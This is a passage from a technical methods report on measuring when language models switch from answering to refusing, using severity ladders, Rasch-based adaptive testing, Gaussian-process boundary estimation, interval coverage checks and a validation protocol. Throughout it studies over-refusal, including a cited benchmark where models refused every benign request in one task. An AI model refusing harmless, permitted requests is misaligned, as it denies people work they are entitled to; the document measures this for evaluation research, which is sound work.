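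The evaluator can choose requests with psi-marginal, then fit the beta-binomial model to all the replies, with η as a fifth parameter. In Schütt and colleagues' simulations, splitting the true blocks into smaller ones could make the intervals too narrow, while merging blocks did no harm as long as the variation was random. Merging can hide a steady change, so the evaluator should keep replies from before and after a suspected model update in separate blocks. The fit can show that replies vary more than they should, but not whether the cause is wording, an update or something else.

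## How can a threshold be estimated over many prompts and several dimensions?

Even a narrow, well-calibrated interval applies only to the series of requests that produced it. A model that switches at rung 9 on accusations against institutions may switch at rung 6 on medical questions and rung 13 on tax questions. To describe the model as a whole, an evaluator needs to use several ladders on a shared severity scale, so that rung 9 represents about the same severity on each, and estimate how much their thresholds differ.

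### A model of many ladders

A hierarchical model describes these differences at two levels. The threshold on ladder j is

t_j = μ + u_j

where μ is the average threshold over all ladders of the kind that interests the evaluator, and u_j is the amount by which ladder j departs from that average. The departures have a standard deviation of s. Below this level, the replies on each ladder follow a refusal curve with that ladder's own threshold.

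If μ is 9.3 and s is 2, about 95% of ladders have thresholds between 5.4 and 13.2. Both μ and s are worth reporting, because a model's threshold on a new subject is hard to predict when s is large. Real values of s could be large. In the biology benchmark of Weidener and colleagues, the Claude models refused about a tenth of benign requests for one task and all of them for another.

The precision of μ follows in three steps. A trial with refusal probability P supplies k²P(1 − P) units of information about a ladder's threshold, which is k²/4 when the request lies exactly at the threshold. With n trials placed there, the estimate for that ladder has an error variance of 4/(k²n). Each estimated threshold therefore varies around μ with variance s² + 4/(k²n), and averaging over L independent ladders divides this by L:

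variance of the mean = s²/L + 4/(k²nL)

The second term depends only on nL, the total number of queries. With 400 queries, s = 2 and k = 1, it is always 0.01, and the first term decides the result:

| Ladders | Trials per ladder | s²/L | 4/(k²nL) | Standard error of μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 4.00 | 0.01 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

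An evaluator who uses all 400 queries on one ladder can estimate that ladder's threshold to within about 0.1 rungs, but the model's average threshold only to within about 2 rungs.

Some of the ten trials on a new ladder go to finding the switch, so not all of them will be well placed. Results from earlier ladders help by supplying a prior for the next one, centred on the current estimate of μ. Poor placement also adds little error in this example. If every trial gave only half the ideal information, the standard error with 40 ladders would rise from 0.33 to 0.35.

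The real limit is the work of writing and checking ladders. Suppose one ladder costs as much as c queries. For a fixed total budget, the variance is smallest when

n = 2√c/(ks)

With c = 100, this gives 10 trials per ladder when s = 2 and 40 when s = 0.5, because adding ladders is less useful when they are similar.

The value s = 2 is invented, and a real study should estimate it from a pilot. If the pilot runs ten ladders with 20 well-placed trials each, and the ten estimated thresholds have a variance of 4.2, sampling error accounts for 0.2 of that and leaves s² = 4. With only ten ladders, the 95% interval for s would run from about 1.3 to 3.7, so the evaluator should update s as more ladders come in.

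The formula also assumes that the ladders are independent. If 40 ladders cover ten subjects, with four ladders each, and three quarters of s² comes from differences between subjects, the standard error is 0.58 rather than 0.33. Adding subjects then reduces the error more than adding ladders on existing subjects. If the model answers every request on a ladder, that ladder should stay in the analysis as "above rung 16", because dropping it would pull the average toward the mild end.

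Comparing two models is easier, provided both are tested on the same ladders. If their thresholds have a correlation of 0.9 across ladders, the difference between their average thresholds has a standard error of 0.20 with 40 ladders and ten trials per ladder for each model. With a different set of 40 ladders for each model, the standard error would be 0.47.

### The Rasch model and adaptive testing

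Educational testing offers a way to do without ladders. The Rasch model gives every request, or item, a difficulty β and every language model an ability θ. For needless refusals, passing an item means answering a harmless request, and

P(answer) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

The chance of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−(β − θ))), a logistic refusal curve with slope 1, where β replaces severity and θ is the threshold. Both are in logits, the units of log-odds. The evaluator estimates β from the replies of a group of models instead of asking anyone how severe an item is.

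Under this formula, the log-odds of an answer differ between two models by θ₁ − θ₂ on every item. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on which items the evaluator uses, a property psychometricians call specific objectivity. This property fails if some items have steeper curves than others.

Adaptive testing presents the calibrated items one at a time, and the program updates its estimate of θ after each reply before choosing the next item. A reply gives P(1 − P) units of information about θ, so the best choice is the unused item whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate. If the estimate is 0.3, an item with β = 0 gives 0.24 units, one with β = 1 gives 0.22, and one with β = 3 gives only 0.06. Choosing rungs by expected entropy follows the same idea, but uses a ladder instead of a bank of unrelated requests.

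### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, apply this to language models and call their method Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. It covers several behaviours, including over-refusal. They wrote 500 over-refusal items by combining harmless requests with features known to trigger needless refusals. Nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters responded to each item up to 40 times, and a judge model labelled the replies. The researchers kept the 299 items that at least one model answered between 20% and 80% of the time, and fitted the Rasch model to them.

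The calibration was fairly stable. When the researchers left out one of the nine models and refitted the rest, the typical item moved by 0.08 logits, and no model's ability moved by more than 0.03. The item shifts were still about 2.5 times as large as chance would produce if the Rasch model were exactly right. Even so, the Rasch model predicted a hidden tenth of the model–item results better than versions with separate slopes or extra dimensions did. Nine models are probably too few to estimate those extra parameters.

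The method can also search for new items near a given model's 50% point. The search tries combinations of base requests and features, measures the share p of replies that are answers, and gives each item the reward

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

An item scores 1 if the model answers it half the time, 0.5 if the model answers it 75% of the time, and 0 if the model always answers or always refuses. The search tries combinations more often when they are similar to earlier successes. It uses only the target model's replies, so Wang and colleagues checked the items it found by giving them to all nine models and calibrating them. Across the nine targets, the average predicted chance that a model would answer the items found for it ranged from 0.48 to 0.61, close to the intended 0.5. Leaving out each target's replies to its own items hardly changed these averages, so the result does not depend on those replies.

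To place a new model, the program starts with five items spread over the difficulty range and then picks the most informative item each time, with 40 trials per item. It stops when the estimate has moved by less than 0.02 logits three times in a row, or after 50 further items. The researchers tried this on five models from families outside the original nine and compared the results with estimates from the full bank:

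| Model | Adaptive estimate | Full-bank estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.60 | +0.46 |
| granite-4.1-8b | −0.56 | −0.54 |
| phi-4 | +0.08 | −0.25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −1.41 | −1.18 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | −1.81 | −2.20 |

The nine reference models ranged from −1.27 to +0.81. For the four new models inside that range, the two estimates differed by 0.18 logits on average, enough to change a 50% chance of an answer to about 54%. For Falcon, the only new model outside that range, they differed by 0.38. Searching for about 50 new items near Falcon's boundary moved its adaptive estimate to −2.34, much closer to the −2.22 estimated from all the items. Those new items first had to be run on all nine reference models, which took about 18,000 queries.

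The gap of 0.33 for phi-4 is too large to be explained by sampling error. Even the shortest possible run, eight items with 40 trials each, would have a sampling error of only about 0.11 logits if all the items lay near the boundary. A likelier cause is that individual items deviate from the Rasch prediction. Predicted and observed answer rates on the items from the search typically differed by about 17 percentage points, compared with the 8 points expected from chance alone. This suggests that a model's log-odds on a single item differ from the prediction by roughly 0.6 logits.

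When items replace ladders in the budget formula, it gives an error of about 0.24 logits for a run of eight items with 40 trials each, in line with the gaps in the table. Two trials on each of 160 items near the boundary would use the same 320 queries and cut the error to about 0.12. Forty trials per item are useful for calibrating an item bank, but they are an inefficient use of queries when testing a new model.

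### Why 50% items do not give a severity

The search can find fifty requests that a model answers half the time without showing where the model's threshold lies on a scale people would recognise. A difficulty of +0.5 means that the nine reference models tended to refuse the item. Two items can have the same difficulty even if the models reacted to an alarming word in one and a sensitive topic in the other. Because every over-refusal item is meant to be harmless, the scale measures how readily these models refuse an item, not how much harm a reply could do.

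The zero point also depends on the group, because the fit sets the nine models' average ability to zero. If ability falls from −0.2 to −0.6 in a new version, a developer knows that the new version refuses more harmless requests, but not whether more specific questions, a missing statement of purpose or certain words trigger the added refusals.

An evaluator could connect the two scales by having people rate every item on named attributes and testing how well the ratings predict difficulty. If the ratings predict it well, the evaluator can roughly translate a shift in θ into a change in severity. Otherwise, the items may still be good for ranking models, but a ladder is better for locating a policy.

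### Boundaries in two dimensions

A ladder varies one attribute. If the evaluator varies two, such as how specific the requested accusation is and how fully the user explains its purpose, each prompt is a point on a plane, and the threshold is a contour, the line along which the refusal probability is 50%. Each ladder follows a straight path across the plane and locates the one point where that path crosses the contour.

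For an invented example, let the 16 rungs measure specificity, and let purpose run from 0 (none given) to 4 (fully explained):

| Purpose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the specificity scale | 9.3 | 10.6 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 11.3 |

Giving a purpose shifts this model's threshold somewhat, but adding further detail soon makes no difference. An evaluator who measured the threshold only at the lowest and highest purpose levels and drew a straight line between them would estimate it at 9.8 for purpose 1, which is 0.8 rungs too low. QUEST+ can handle several dimensions, but the experimenter has to choose the form of the relationship between purpose and threshold beforehand. A grid avoids that choice, but running ten trials for each of the 80 combinations takes 800 queries, and a third attribute with five levels would raise that to 4,000.

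### Gaussian-process classification

A more flexible method assumes only that similar requests have similar refusal probabilities. It gives each request a hidden score f, with

P(refuse) = Φ(f)

where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. A score of 0 means 50%, so the contour is the line where f = 0. The scores have a Gaussian-process prior, a probability distribution over whole surfaces. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the scores of two requests go together. One common kernel gives a correlation of e^(−d²/2ℓ²) for requests a distance d apart. With a length scale ℓ of 3 rungs, the correlation is 0.95 at one rung, 0.61 at three and 0.14 at six.

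One reply therefore also updates the estimates for requests that the evaluator never sent. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) derived a formula for this effect in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*. Suppose every score starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each request has an even chance of lying on the refusing side of the contour. After one refusal, that chance rises to 75% for the refused request, 64% for a request three rungs away and 53% for one six rungs away.

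Hearing research has a close parallel. Cox and de Vries (2015), in *A Bayesian binary classification approach to pure tone audiometry*, treat the quietest audible level as a smooth curve over pitch. Each tone is a point on a plane of pitch and loudness, and the listener's reply labels it "heard" or "not heard". The fitted curve has an uncertainty band. Each reply also informs the estimate at neighbouring pitches, so the listener doesn't need a separate test at every standard pitch.

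### Choosing requests near the contour

Finding where a function lies above or below a chosen level is known as level-set estimation. A method built for it doesn't waste queries on learning whether a mild request has a 2% or a 5% chance of refusal. One simple rule, the straddle, scores each candidate request as

−|m| + 1.96·σ

where m is the estimated value of f and σ is its uncertainty. Candidates score well if they seem close to the contour or if the method knows little about them. A request with m = 0.1 and σ = 0.3 scores 0.49, while one with m = 1 and σ = 1 scores 0.96, so the evaluator sends the second.

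The straddle rule scores each candidate request using only the estimate at that point. Requests at the edges of the plane have neighbours on fewer sides, so their estimates stay uncertain for longer and the rule tends to pick them too often. Letham and colleagues compared the straddle rule with rules that calculate how a reply would change the estimated boundary across the whole space, and with a baseline that spreads its queries evenly regardless of the replies.

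In a two-dimensional test, every rule built for level sets beat the even spread, and the straddle was among the best. In an eight-dimensional test, the straddle did no better than the even spread, while the best whole-space rules clearly beat it. On a six-dimensional problem, one rule that considered only the candidate placed 99% of its queries near an edge. For two attributes, then, the choice of rule matters little. With many attributes, an even spread is reasonable for an evaluator who wants to send all the requests at once.

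The two-dimensional and eight-dimensional tests simulated tasks where a guess is right half the time, so the response probability ranged only from 50% to 100%. The probability of refusal can range from 0% to 100%, which makes each reply more informative, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on refusals.

### AEPsych and its assumptions

*Adaptive nonparametric psychophysics* (Owen, Browder and colleagues, 2021) introduced AEPsych, free software that combines Gaussian processes with level-set rules. It can constrain the modeled response to rise along one dimension, such as intensity, and leave the others unconstrained. For refusals, the response would be constrained to rise with severity. Purpose could be left unconstrained, since an odd explanation might make a model more likely to refuse.

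*Saccade-Contingent Rendering* (2024) describes an experiment that used AEPsych to measure thresholds in two dimensions. People judged the orientation of striped patterns that varied in fineness and in how long they stayed on the screen after an eye movement, from 0 to 500 milliseconds. AEPsych chose which combinations of fineness and duration to show. The researchers then used the fitted surface to find the finest pattern that people judged correctly 75% of the time at each duration. This gave them a curve of thresholds instead of a single number.

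According to AEPsych's *Adaptive experimentation for psychophysics*, the software normally runs as a server that exchanges messages with the experimenter's own program. That program could send requests to a language model. But the software might select a specificity of 7.4 and a purpose of 2.1, and there may be no request with those values. The evaluator would need a pool of requests that people had already rated on both attributes, and would send the one closest to the selected values.

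Smoothness is the assumption most likely to fail. Two requests with almost the same ratings can get very different replies because of a single word. Owen and colleagues note that their method almost never needs to repeat a stimulus exactly, since a close neighbour is more informative. With refusals, this also helps by sampling many wordings. But if the pool has only one request in some part of the plane, its wording can distort the contour there. Using several wordings in each region, or adding a term for each wording to the statistical model, would reduce the problem.

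The fit also depends on the kernel. If the length scale is too long, the fit smooths away a real bend in the contour, and if it is too short, each reply adds little to the estimate at nearby points. Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun (2024), in *NEST*, note that Gaussian-process methods need a suitable kernel to perform well and that one can be hard to choose. They replace the Gaussian process with a neural network. A more cautious option keeps the usual S-shaped curve along severity and uses a Gaussian process only for how its threshold and slope change with the other attributes. This should need fewer replies if refusal follows such a curve.

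Contours are harder to compare than single numbers because they can cross. One model's contour may lie above another's when the user gives no purpose and below it when the user explains one in full, in which case neither model is stricter overall. The evaluator can report thresholds at a few fixed levels of detail about the user's purpose. The evaluator can also report the share of the plane that each model answers, but like a refusal rate, this share depends on how much of each kind of request the plane contains.

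### Other meanings of "decision boundary"

Some papers on language models use similar terms for different things. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) study a "safety decision boundary". They record a model's internal activity at the end of each prompt and keep the two dimensions that vary most across prompts. Harmful prompts, harmless prompts that tend to draw refusals, and other harmless prompts form separate clusters. The harmless prompts that tend to draw refusals often lie near the border between the safe and unsafe regions. The researchers use this geometry to select prompts for a test of over-refusal in seven languages.

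This boundary separates groups of prompts in a plot of the model's internal states. The plot's axes have no named meaning, and it doesn't show the refusal probability at any point. The model might always refuse a prompt close to the boundary. Park and colleagues found that a model's internal judgement of harm can change with little effect on its refusals, so distance from such a boundary is at best a hint about which prompts to test. It could help to build a pool of candidate requests for an open-weight model, but the threshold would then have to be estimated from the model's replies.

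Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, define the boundary through complete replies. A prompt lies on it when the model's two most likely replies, word for word, are equally probable. The height of their surface at a prompt is

(ln P₁ − ln P₂)²

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of those two replies, so the boundary is where the height is zero. Nobody can list every possible reply, so they sample a large number, for example 2,500 per prompt, and use the two most probable ones in the sample.

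A refusal threshold can be far from this boundary. Suppose a model has two stock refusals, each with a probability of 45%, and answers the other 10% of the time. These two most likely replies tie, so the prompt is on the boundary, even though the model refuses 90% of the time. Now suppose the model gives one stock refusal half the time and otherwise gives one of many answers, none with a probability above 0.1%. This prompt is at the 50% refusal threshold, but its height on the surface is more than 38.

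Liang and colleagues found that the surface for a set of harmful requests was flatter after safety training, which they interpret as broad regions that favour refusal. A low height only means that the top two replies are about equally likely, and both could be answers, so the evaluator would have to check the replies to confirm this interpretation. If the evaluator adds up the probabilities of all refusals and of all answers, then compares the two totals, they are equal at the 50% threshold. With sampled replies, the refusal total is the refusal rate, which takes far fewer than 2,500 replies to estimate.

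## How many queries do adaptive methods save, and can their intervals be trusted?

Adaptive methods save queries by concentrating them near the threshold. For a logistic curve, a short calculation gives the largest possible saving.

### The largest possible saving

If the evaluator knows the slope k and there are no lapses, a trial with refusal probability P gives k²P(1 − P) units of information about the threshold, as in the calculation for many ladders. This is at most k²/4.

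Now suppose the evaluator spreads the trials evenly over a range R that contains the whole rise of the curve. The average information per trial is

(1/R) ∫ k²P(1 − P) dx

A logistic curve rises at the rate dP/dx = kP(1 − P), so the integral equals k times the total rise, which is 1. The average is therefore k/R, and the best possible trial beats the average trial by a factor of

(k²/4) / (k/R) = kR/4

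This factor is 4 on the invented ladder, which has 16 rungs and a slope of 1. Forty queries placed exactly at the threshold would therefore give the same standard error, 0.32 rungs, as 160 evenly spread ones.

No real method reaches this limit, because nobody knows the threshold in advance. On the invented ladder, a one-rung staircase averages 0.20 units per query once it has settled, compared with 0.0625 for an even spread. It therefore needs about 50 queries to match the even spread's 160, or 58 if it has to climb from rung 1 first.

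Adaptive methods save more queries when the curve is steeper, because the informative zone is narrower and an even spread wastes more of its trials outside it. With a slope of 4, the formula gives a factor of 16, but the actual limit on the invented ladder is about 12 because no rung lies exactly at 9.3.

Adaptive methods save fewer queries when the evaluator already knows roughly where the threshold is. For example, if an earlier version of the model shows that only rungs 7 to 12 matter, the evaluator can spread trials evenly over those six rungs and collect 0.15 units per trial. An adaptive method can then reduce the number of queries by a factor of 1.7 at most, and a settled staircase needs only about a quarter fewer queries than this even spread.

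An unknown slope also reduces the saving, because measuring it requires trials away from the threshold. The best trials for estimating the slope have refusal probabilities near 8% and 92%. A similar calculation gives a maximum saving for the slope of about 0.13kR, or roughly twofold on the invented ladder. These trials provide little information about the threshold (0.076 units each), so a method that estimates both the slope and the threshold saves less on the threshold.

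The importance of the starting range explains an old dispute in psychophysics. Hill (2001), in *Testing Hypotheses About Psychometric Functions*, describes a 1988 article titled "The Method of Constant Stimuli is Efficient" and a 1990 reply titled "The Method of Constant Stimuli is Inefficient". The first article did not allow for uncertainty about where to place the stimulus levels. The reply fixed the levels in advance from an imprecise guess, so they often missed the informative part of the curve, and QUEST did better from the same starting point.

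### What simulations of perception found

Published simulations of yes–no vision tasks agree fairly well with the formula. Each method ran 10,000 times per condition on an artificial observer with a logistic curve and lapse rates of 2% at both ends. When 1,000 trials covered a range three times as wide as the rising part of the curve, the threshold estimates had a standard deviation equivalent to 0.18 rungs on the invented curve, compared with the formula's prediction of 0.17. Confining the trials to the rising part reduced the standard deviation to about 0.13, compared with a prediction of 0.10. Some of the excess is expected because the simulations also estimated the slope and both lapse rates.

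The same simulations tested QUEST under ideal conditions, giving it the observer's true curve shape. In a task where guessing is right half the time, QUEST needed roughly a third as many trials as well-placed constant stimuli to locate the threshold with the same precision. But the data it collected were poor for estimating the curve's other parameters. The fitted curve's rising part averaged only 66% of its true width after 100 trials and 72% after 1,000. In the yes–no task, fewer than 60% of QUEST runs typically produced data from which all four parameters of the curve could be estimated. Ordinary staircases also did worse than constant stimuli on this measure.

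The best yes–no design used two interleaved staircases that started at opposite ends of the scale. One had upward steps four times as large as its downward steps, and the other did the reverse. With 300 trials or more, this design gave unbiased estimates of the threshold, the slope and both lapse rates. It would not fit on the invented ladder, because the large steps would have to be between 7 and 18 rungs. An evaluator can get much of the benefit by running an ordinary adaptive method and adding some fixed trials at both ends of the ladder.

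All of these simulations used an artificial observer whose trials were independent. The researchers advised running 50% more trials with real people, who are less dependable, and the same caution seems sensible for language models.

### What coverage means

An adaptive method that saves queries is of little use if its intervals are unreliable. Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true threshold. An evaluator can measure it by simulating many models with known thresholds, running the whole procedure on each, and counting how often the interval contains the threshold. A 95% interval should do so about 95% of the time. With 2,000 simulated models, the estimated coverage has a standard error of half a percentage point.

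If the simulated thresholds come from the method's assumed prior and the assumed curve is correct, a Bayesian 95% interval has exactly 95% coverage on average. Coverage can still be lower for particular thresholds, especially those the prior makes improbable. A wrong curve can lower coverage much more. In the 20-trial staircase run, fixing the slope at 4 instead of 1 made the interval 40% as wide as it should have been. If the estimates are normally distributed around the true threshold, intervals that narrow contain it only 57% of the time.

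The evaluator should also record the width of the intervals, because an interval from rung 1 to rung 16 has excellent coverage but doesn't show where the model switches. The direction of the misses matters too, because Hill found intervals with the right overall coverage that missed too often on one side and too rarely on the other. For refusals, such an interval would make a model look too strict more often than too lenient, or the reverse.

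Hill mainly studied the bootstrap, which calculates intervals by simulation. The experimenter fits a curve to the replies, uses it to simulate new replies to the same stimuli, and fits another curve to those. After many repetitions, the spread of the fitted thresholds gives the interval. But in an adaptive test, the stimuli depend on earlier replies, so a real repetition of the experiment would have used different stimuli. Simulating with the same stimuli each time therefore leaves out part of the uncertainty.

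To see how much this matters, Hill simulated 500 experiments per condition, with a target coverage of 95.4%. Each experiment began with two blocks of 40 trials, then added ten more blocks, each placed in the largest gap left by the earlier ones on the fitted curve. In yes–no tasks without lapses, coverage for the threshold was close to the target, though slightly low when there were few blocks. When small lapse rates also had to be estimated, coverage fell below the target and the misses became lopsided, increasingly so as blocks were added. Intervals for the slope were even more lopsided.

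As a remedy, Hill proposes simulating the entire experiment, including the rule that chose the stimuli. This is easy when a program ran the staircase, but impossible when a person chose each request by eye. Simulation also doesn't correct a badly estimated slope. The curve fitted to the 20-trial run happened to be much steeper than the true one, so staircases simulated from it would vary too little and the interval would again be too narrow.

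### Decision bias

How readily a person says "yes" can also distort a threshold. Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026), in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, asked 69 people to detect faint grey circles in a checkerboard. An ordinary staircase shows only boards that contain circles. If a cautious person says "no" when unsure, the staircase raises the contrast, just as it would for someone with poor eyesight.

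Tarasi and colleagues' alternative uses blocks of ten trials, five of them with no circles. It adjusts the contrast to reach 70% accuracy over all ten, so false alarms count as well as misses. In a separate test that included empty boards, people were right 71% of the time at the threshold from this method and 84% of the time at the one from the ordinary staircase.

Much of that difference arises because the two methods define the threshold differently. The ordinary staircase is designed to find the point where people detect about 71% of the circles that are present. Participants gave false alarms on roughly 10% of empty boards, so a 71% detection rate corresponds to about 80% accuracy. The study is better evidence that the two definitions differ than that the staircase fails to find the threshold it is designed to find.

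Its supplement, *Validation at 90% Target Accuracy*, shows the effect of bias more clearly with simulated observers. All of them reached 70% accuracy at a contrast of 33, but they differed in how often they gave false alarms. The estimated thresholds were:

| False alarm rate | Ordinary staircase | Constant stimuli | Staircase with empty trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1 | 39.4 | 32.6 |
| 20% | 36.5 | 34.8 | 32.9 |
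| 35% | 31.6 | 29.3 | 33.0 |

Adding empty trials to constant stimuli did not help, because the curve-fitting procedure treated them as just another contrast level.

The 50% threshold on a severity ladder needs no correction for the model's readiness to refuse, because that readiness is what the evaluator wants to measure and correcting for it would remove the result. Unlike a question about whether a hidden circle is present, a borderline request has no correct reply.

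The correction becomes relevant once people have agreed which requests a model should refuse. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats unsafe requests as signals and refusals as "yes" responses. If H is the refusal rate on unsafe requests and FA the rate on safe ones, it calculates

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily.

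Suppose people decide that the invented model should answer rungs 1 to 8 and refuse rungs 9 to 16. With its threshold at 9.3, d′ is 2.75 and c is 0.32. If the threshold moves to 8.3, c falls to −0.08 while d′ stays almost the same, at 2.74. A shift in the threshold is therefore mostly a change in response bias, the kind of change the paper's title attributes to system prompts.

Two other parts of Tarasi and colleagues' design do carry over to refusals. Plainly harmless requests serve a similar purpose to the empty boards by revealing refusals unrelated to severity. A separate test at the estimated threshold checks whether the model behaves there as the estimate predicts.

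### Have the methods been tried on refusals?

No preprint posted since January 2025 appears to have run a staircase, QUEST or the psi method on a language model's refusals. Gondil used a fixed set of requests and applied signal detection to the models' predictions of their own refusals. The closest adaptive work is Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which chooses from a bank of separate items instead of moving along a severity ladder.

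The savings calculated above therefore rest on theory and perception experiments. Recent simulations don't fill the gap. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) includes a simulated yes–no task with thresholds drawn evenly from −3 to 3 and slopes from 0.1 to 2. It scores methods, including psi-marginal, by their combined error in threshold and slope. That score can't show whether a method's intervals contain the true values as often as they should, and the simulated replies come from an ordinary rising curve.

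### A simulation to compare the methods

A more useful simulation for refusals would give bisection, a one-rung staircase, psi and constant stimuli the same budget, say 64 queries on 16 rungs. Bisection would send 16 queries at each of its four steps and follow the majority response, breaking ties at random. The staircase would start at rung 8 and move in steps of four rungs, then two, then one. Psi would estimate the threshold and slope, with lapse rates included. Constant stimuli would send four queries to every rung.

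For the main run, the evaluator would draw 2,000 models with thresholds between 3 and 14 and slopes between 0.5 and 4, and include the invented model as a fixed case. The evaluator would report each method's average error, typical error, and interval coverage and width, except that bisection would get only the error scores because it provides no interval. Fitting the same Bayesian model to the other three sets of replies would separate the effect of choosing good requests from the effect of good analysis.

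The simulation would have four conditions. Nobody has run it yet, so the numbers below are predictions calculated from the invented model's curve.

In the clean-replies case, the curve is logistic, trials are independent and there are no lapses. The standard error should be 0.50 rungs for constant stimuli and about 0.28 for a settled staircase. Psi's standard error cannot be lower than 0.25 and will probably be close to the staircase's, because Psi uses some queries to estimate the slope. Bisection should find the right gap between rungs in about two thirds of runs.

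The lapse rates are 10% at the mild end and 2% at the severe end, which moves the true 50% point to 9.12. The staircase's long-run average should be 9.06, so lapses of about this size should hardly bias it. Psi's intervals should contain the true value close to 95% of the time if Psi estimates the lapse rates, and less often if it sets them to zero.

**Carryover.** All trials take place in one conversation, and having any earlier turns raises the log-odds of refusal by 1.5. Every method should therefore report a threshold near 7.8 instead of the fresh-conversation value of 9.3. More precise methods should have worse coverage. The 95% interval would contain 9.3 about 15% of the time with a standard error of 0.50, but almost never with a standard error of 0.25. Further runs should test persistence and contrast.

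**A curve that rises and then falls.** With F as the logistic function, the refusal probability is

P = F(x − 7) · [1 − 0.8 · F(2(x − 13))]

The refusal rate passes 50% near rung 7, peaks at about 97%, falls back through 50% near rung 13.3 and ends at 20% on rung 16. Because it crosses 50% twice, the correct result is a warning that there is no single threshold. A staircase that starts at rung 8 should settle near rung 7, while one that starts at rung 16 should stay near the top of the ladder and suggest a threshold above it. The psi method would probably report a narrow interval around one crossing. The method of constant stimuli should show the fall directly.

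A few fixed trials would give the adaptive methods the same protection. If the evaluator tested rung 16 five times and raised a warning when the model answered at least twice, this check would catch the falling curve 99% of the time. For a model whose refusal rate rises normally and that answers only 2% of the most severe requests, it would raise a false alarm in about 0.4% of tests.

### Validating a method on a real model

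A simulation can test only the problems that its author thought to include. With a real model the true threshold is unknown, so the evaluator has to compare the adaptive estimate with a slower measurement. A reasonable protocol is:

1. **Run a pilot.** Send each rung five times, check that refusal rises with severity, and have a person check the judge's labels. The evaluator will probably have to write new requests for this. In Jordan's screening of 7,664 public prompts, only 9 to 144 per model drew both refusals and answers.

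2. **Freeze the ladder.** Fix the requests, their wordings, the system prompt, the judge, the rule for choosing requests, the stopping rule and the analysis, then set the pilot replies aside. Changing a rung after seeing the main results is also adaptive selection, and no interval accounts for it.

3. **Start a new conversation for every trial.** Record which model replied and which layer of the service produced any refusal.

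4. **Interleave everything at random.** Mix the adaptive trials with the fixed ones, and mix the trials of any models in the comparison.

5. **Hold out a block of constant stimuli.** Ten trials on each rung are enough for a first check. The adaptive procedure must not use these replies, either to choose requests or to estimate the threshold.

6. **Repeat the measurement on another day.** Use the same frozen ladder and several new random orders.

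7. **Publish every setting and the raw replies.** This includes the date, the model's exact name, the temperature, any reasoning setting, the treatment of partial answers, the starting rung, the step sizes or prior, and every discarded trial.

Both threshold estimates compared in step 5 are uncertain. If the adaptive estimate has a standard error of 0.28 rungs and the estimate from the held-out block has one of 0.32, their difference has a standard error of 0.43, so a gap of more than about 0.8 rungs would be evidence that something is wrong. The evaluator should also compare the refusal rates on individual rungs with the fitted curve, because the two threshold estimates can be close even when the fitted slope is badly off.

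Checking coverage requires many ladders, since agreement on one is not enough, and the evaluator must allow for error in the reference measurement. With the standard errors above, a correctly calibrated 95% interval from the adaptive method would contain the held-out estimate only about 80% of the time. With 100 reference trials per rung, that would rise to about 93%. Even then, an evaluator using 40 ladders could detect only a large failure, because the observed share of intervals containing the estimate would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

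Repeat measurements have a similar limit. Tarasi and colleagues tested 25 people twice and found a reliability of 0.79, but the 95% interval ran from 0.44 to 0.92. The average threshold barely changed between sessions. If one model is measured on one ladder before and after an update, with a standard error of 0.28 rungs each time, a change smaller than about 0.8 rungs could go unnoticed.

The held-out block makes the first study use more queries than constant stimuli alone. But if the adaptive method passes, later measurements can mostly omit the block. On the invented ladder, replacing 160 evenly spread queries with a 58-query staircase saves 102 per measurement, so two measurements save more than the 160 extra queries. The evaluator should still keep a few fixed trials at both ends of the ladder in every run, and repeat the full check when a new model or a new kind of request might change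 the shape of the curve.
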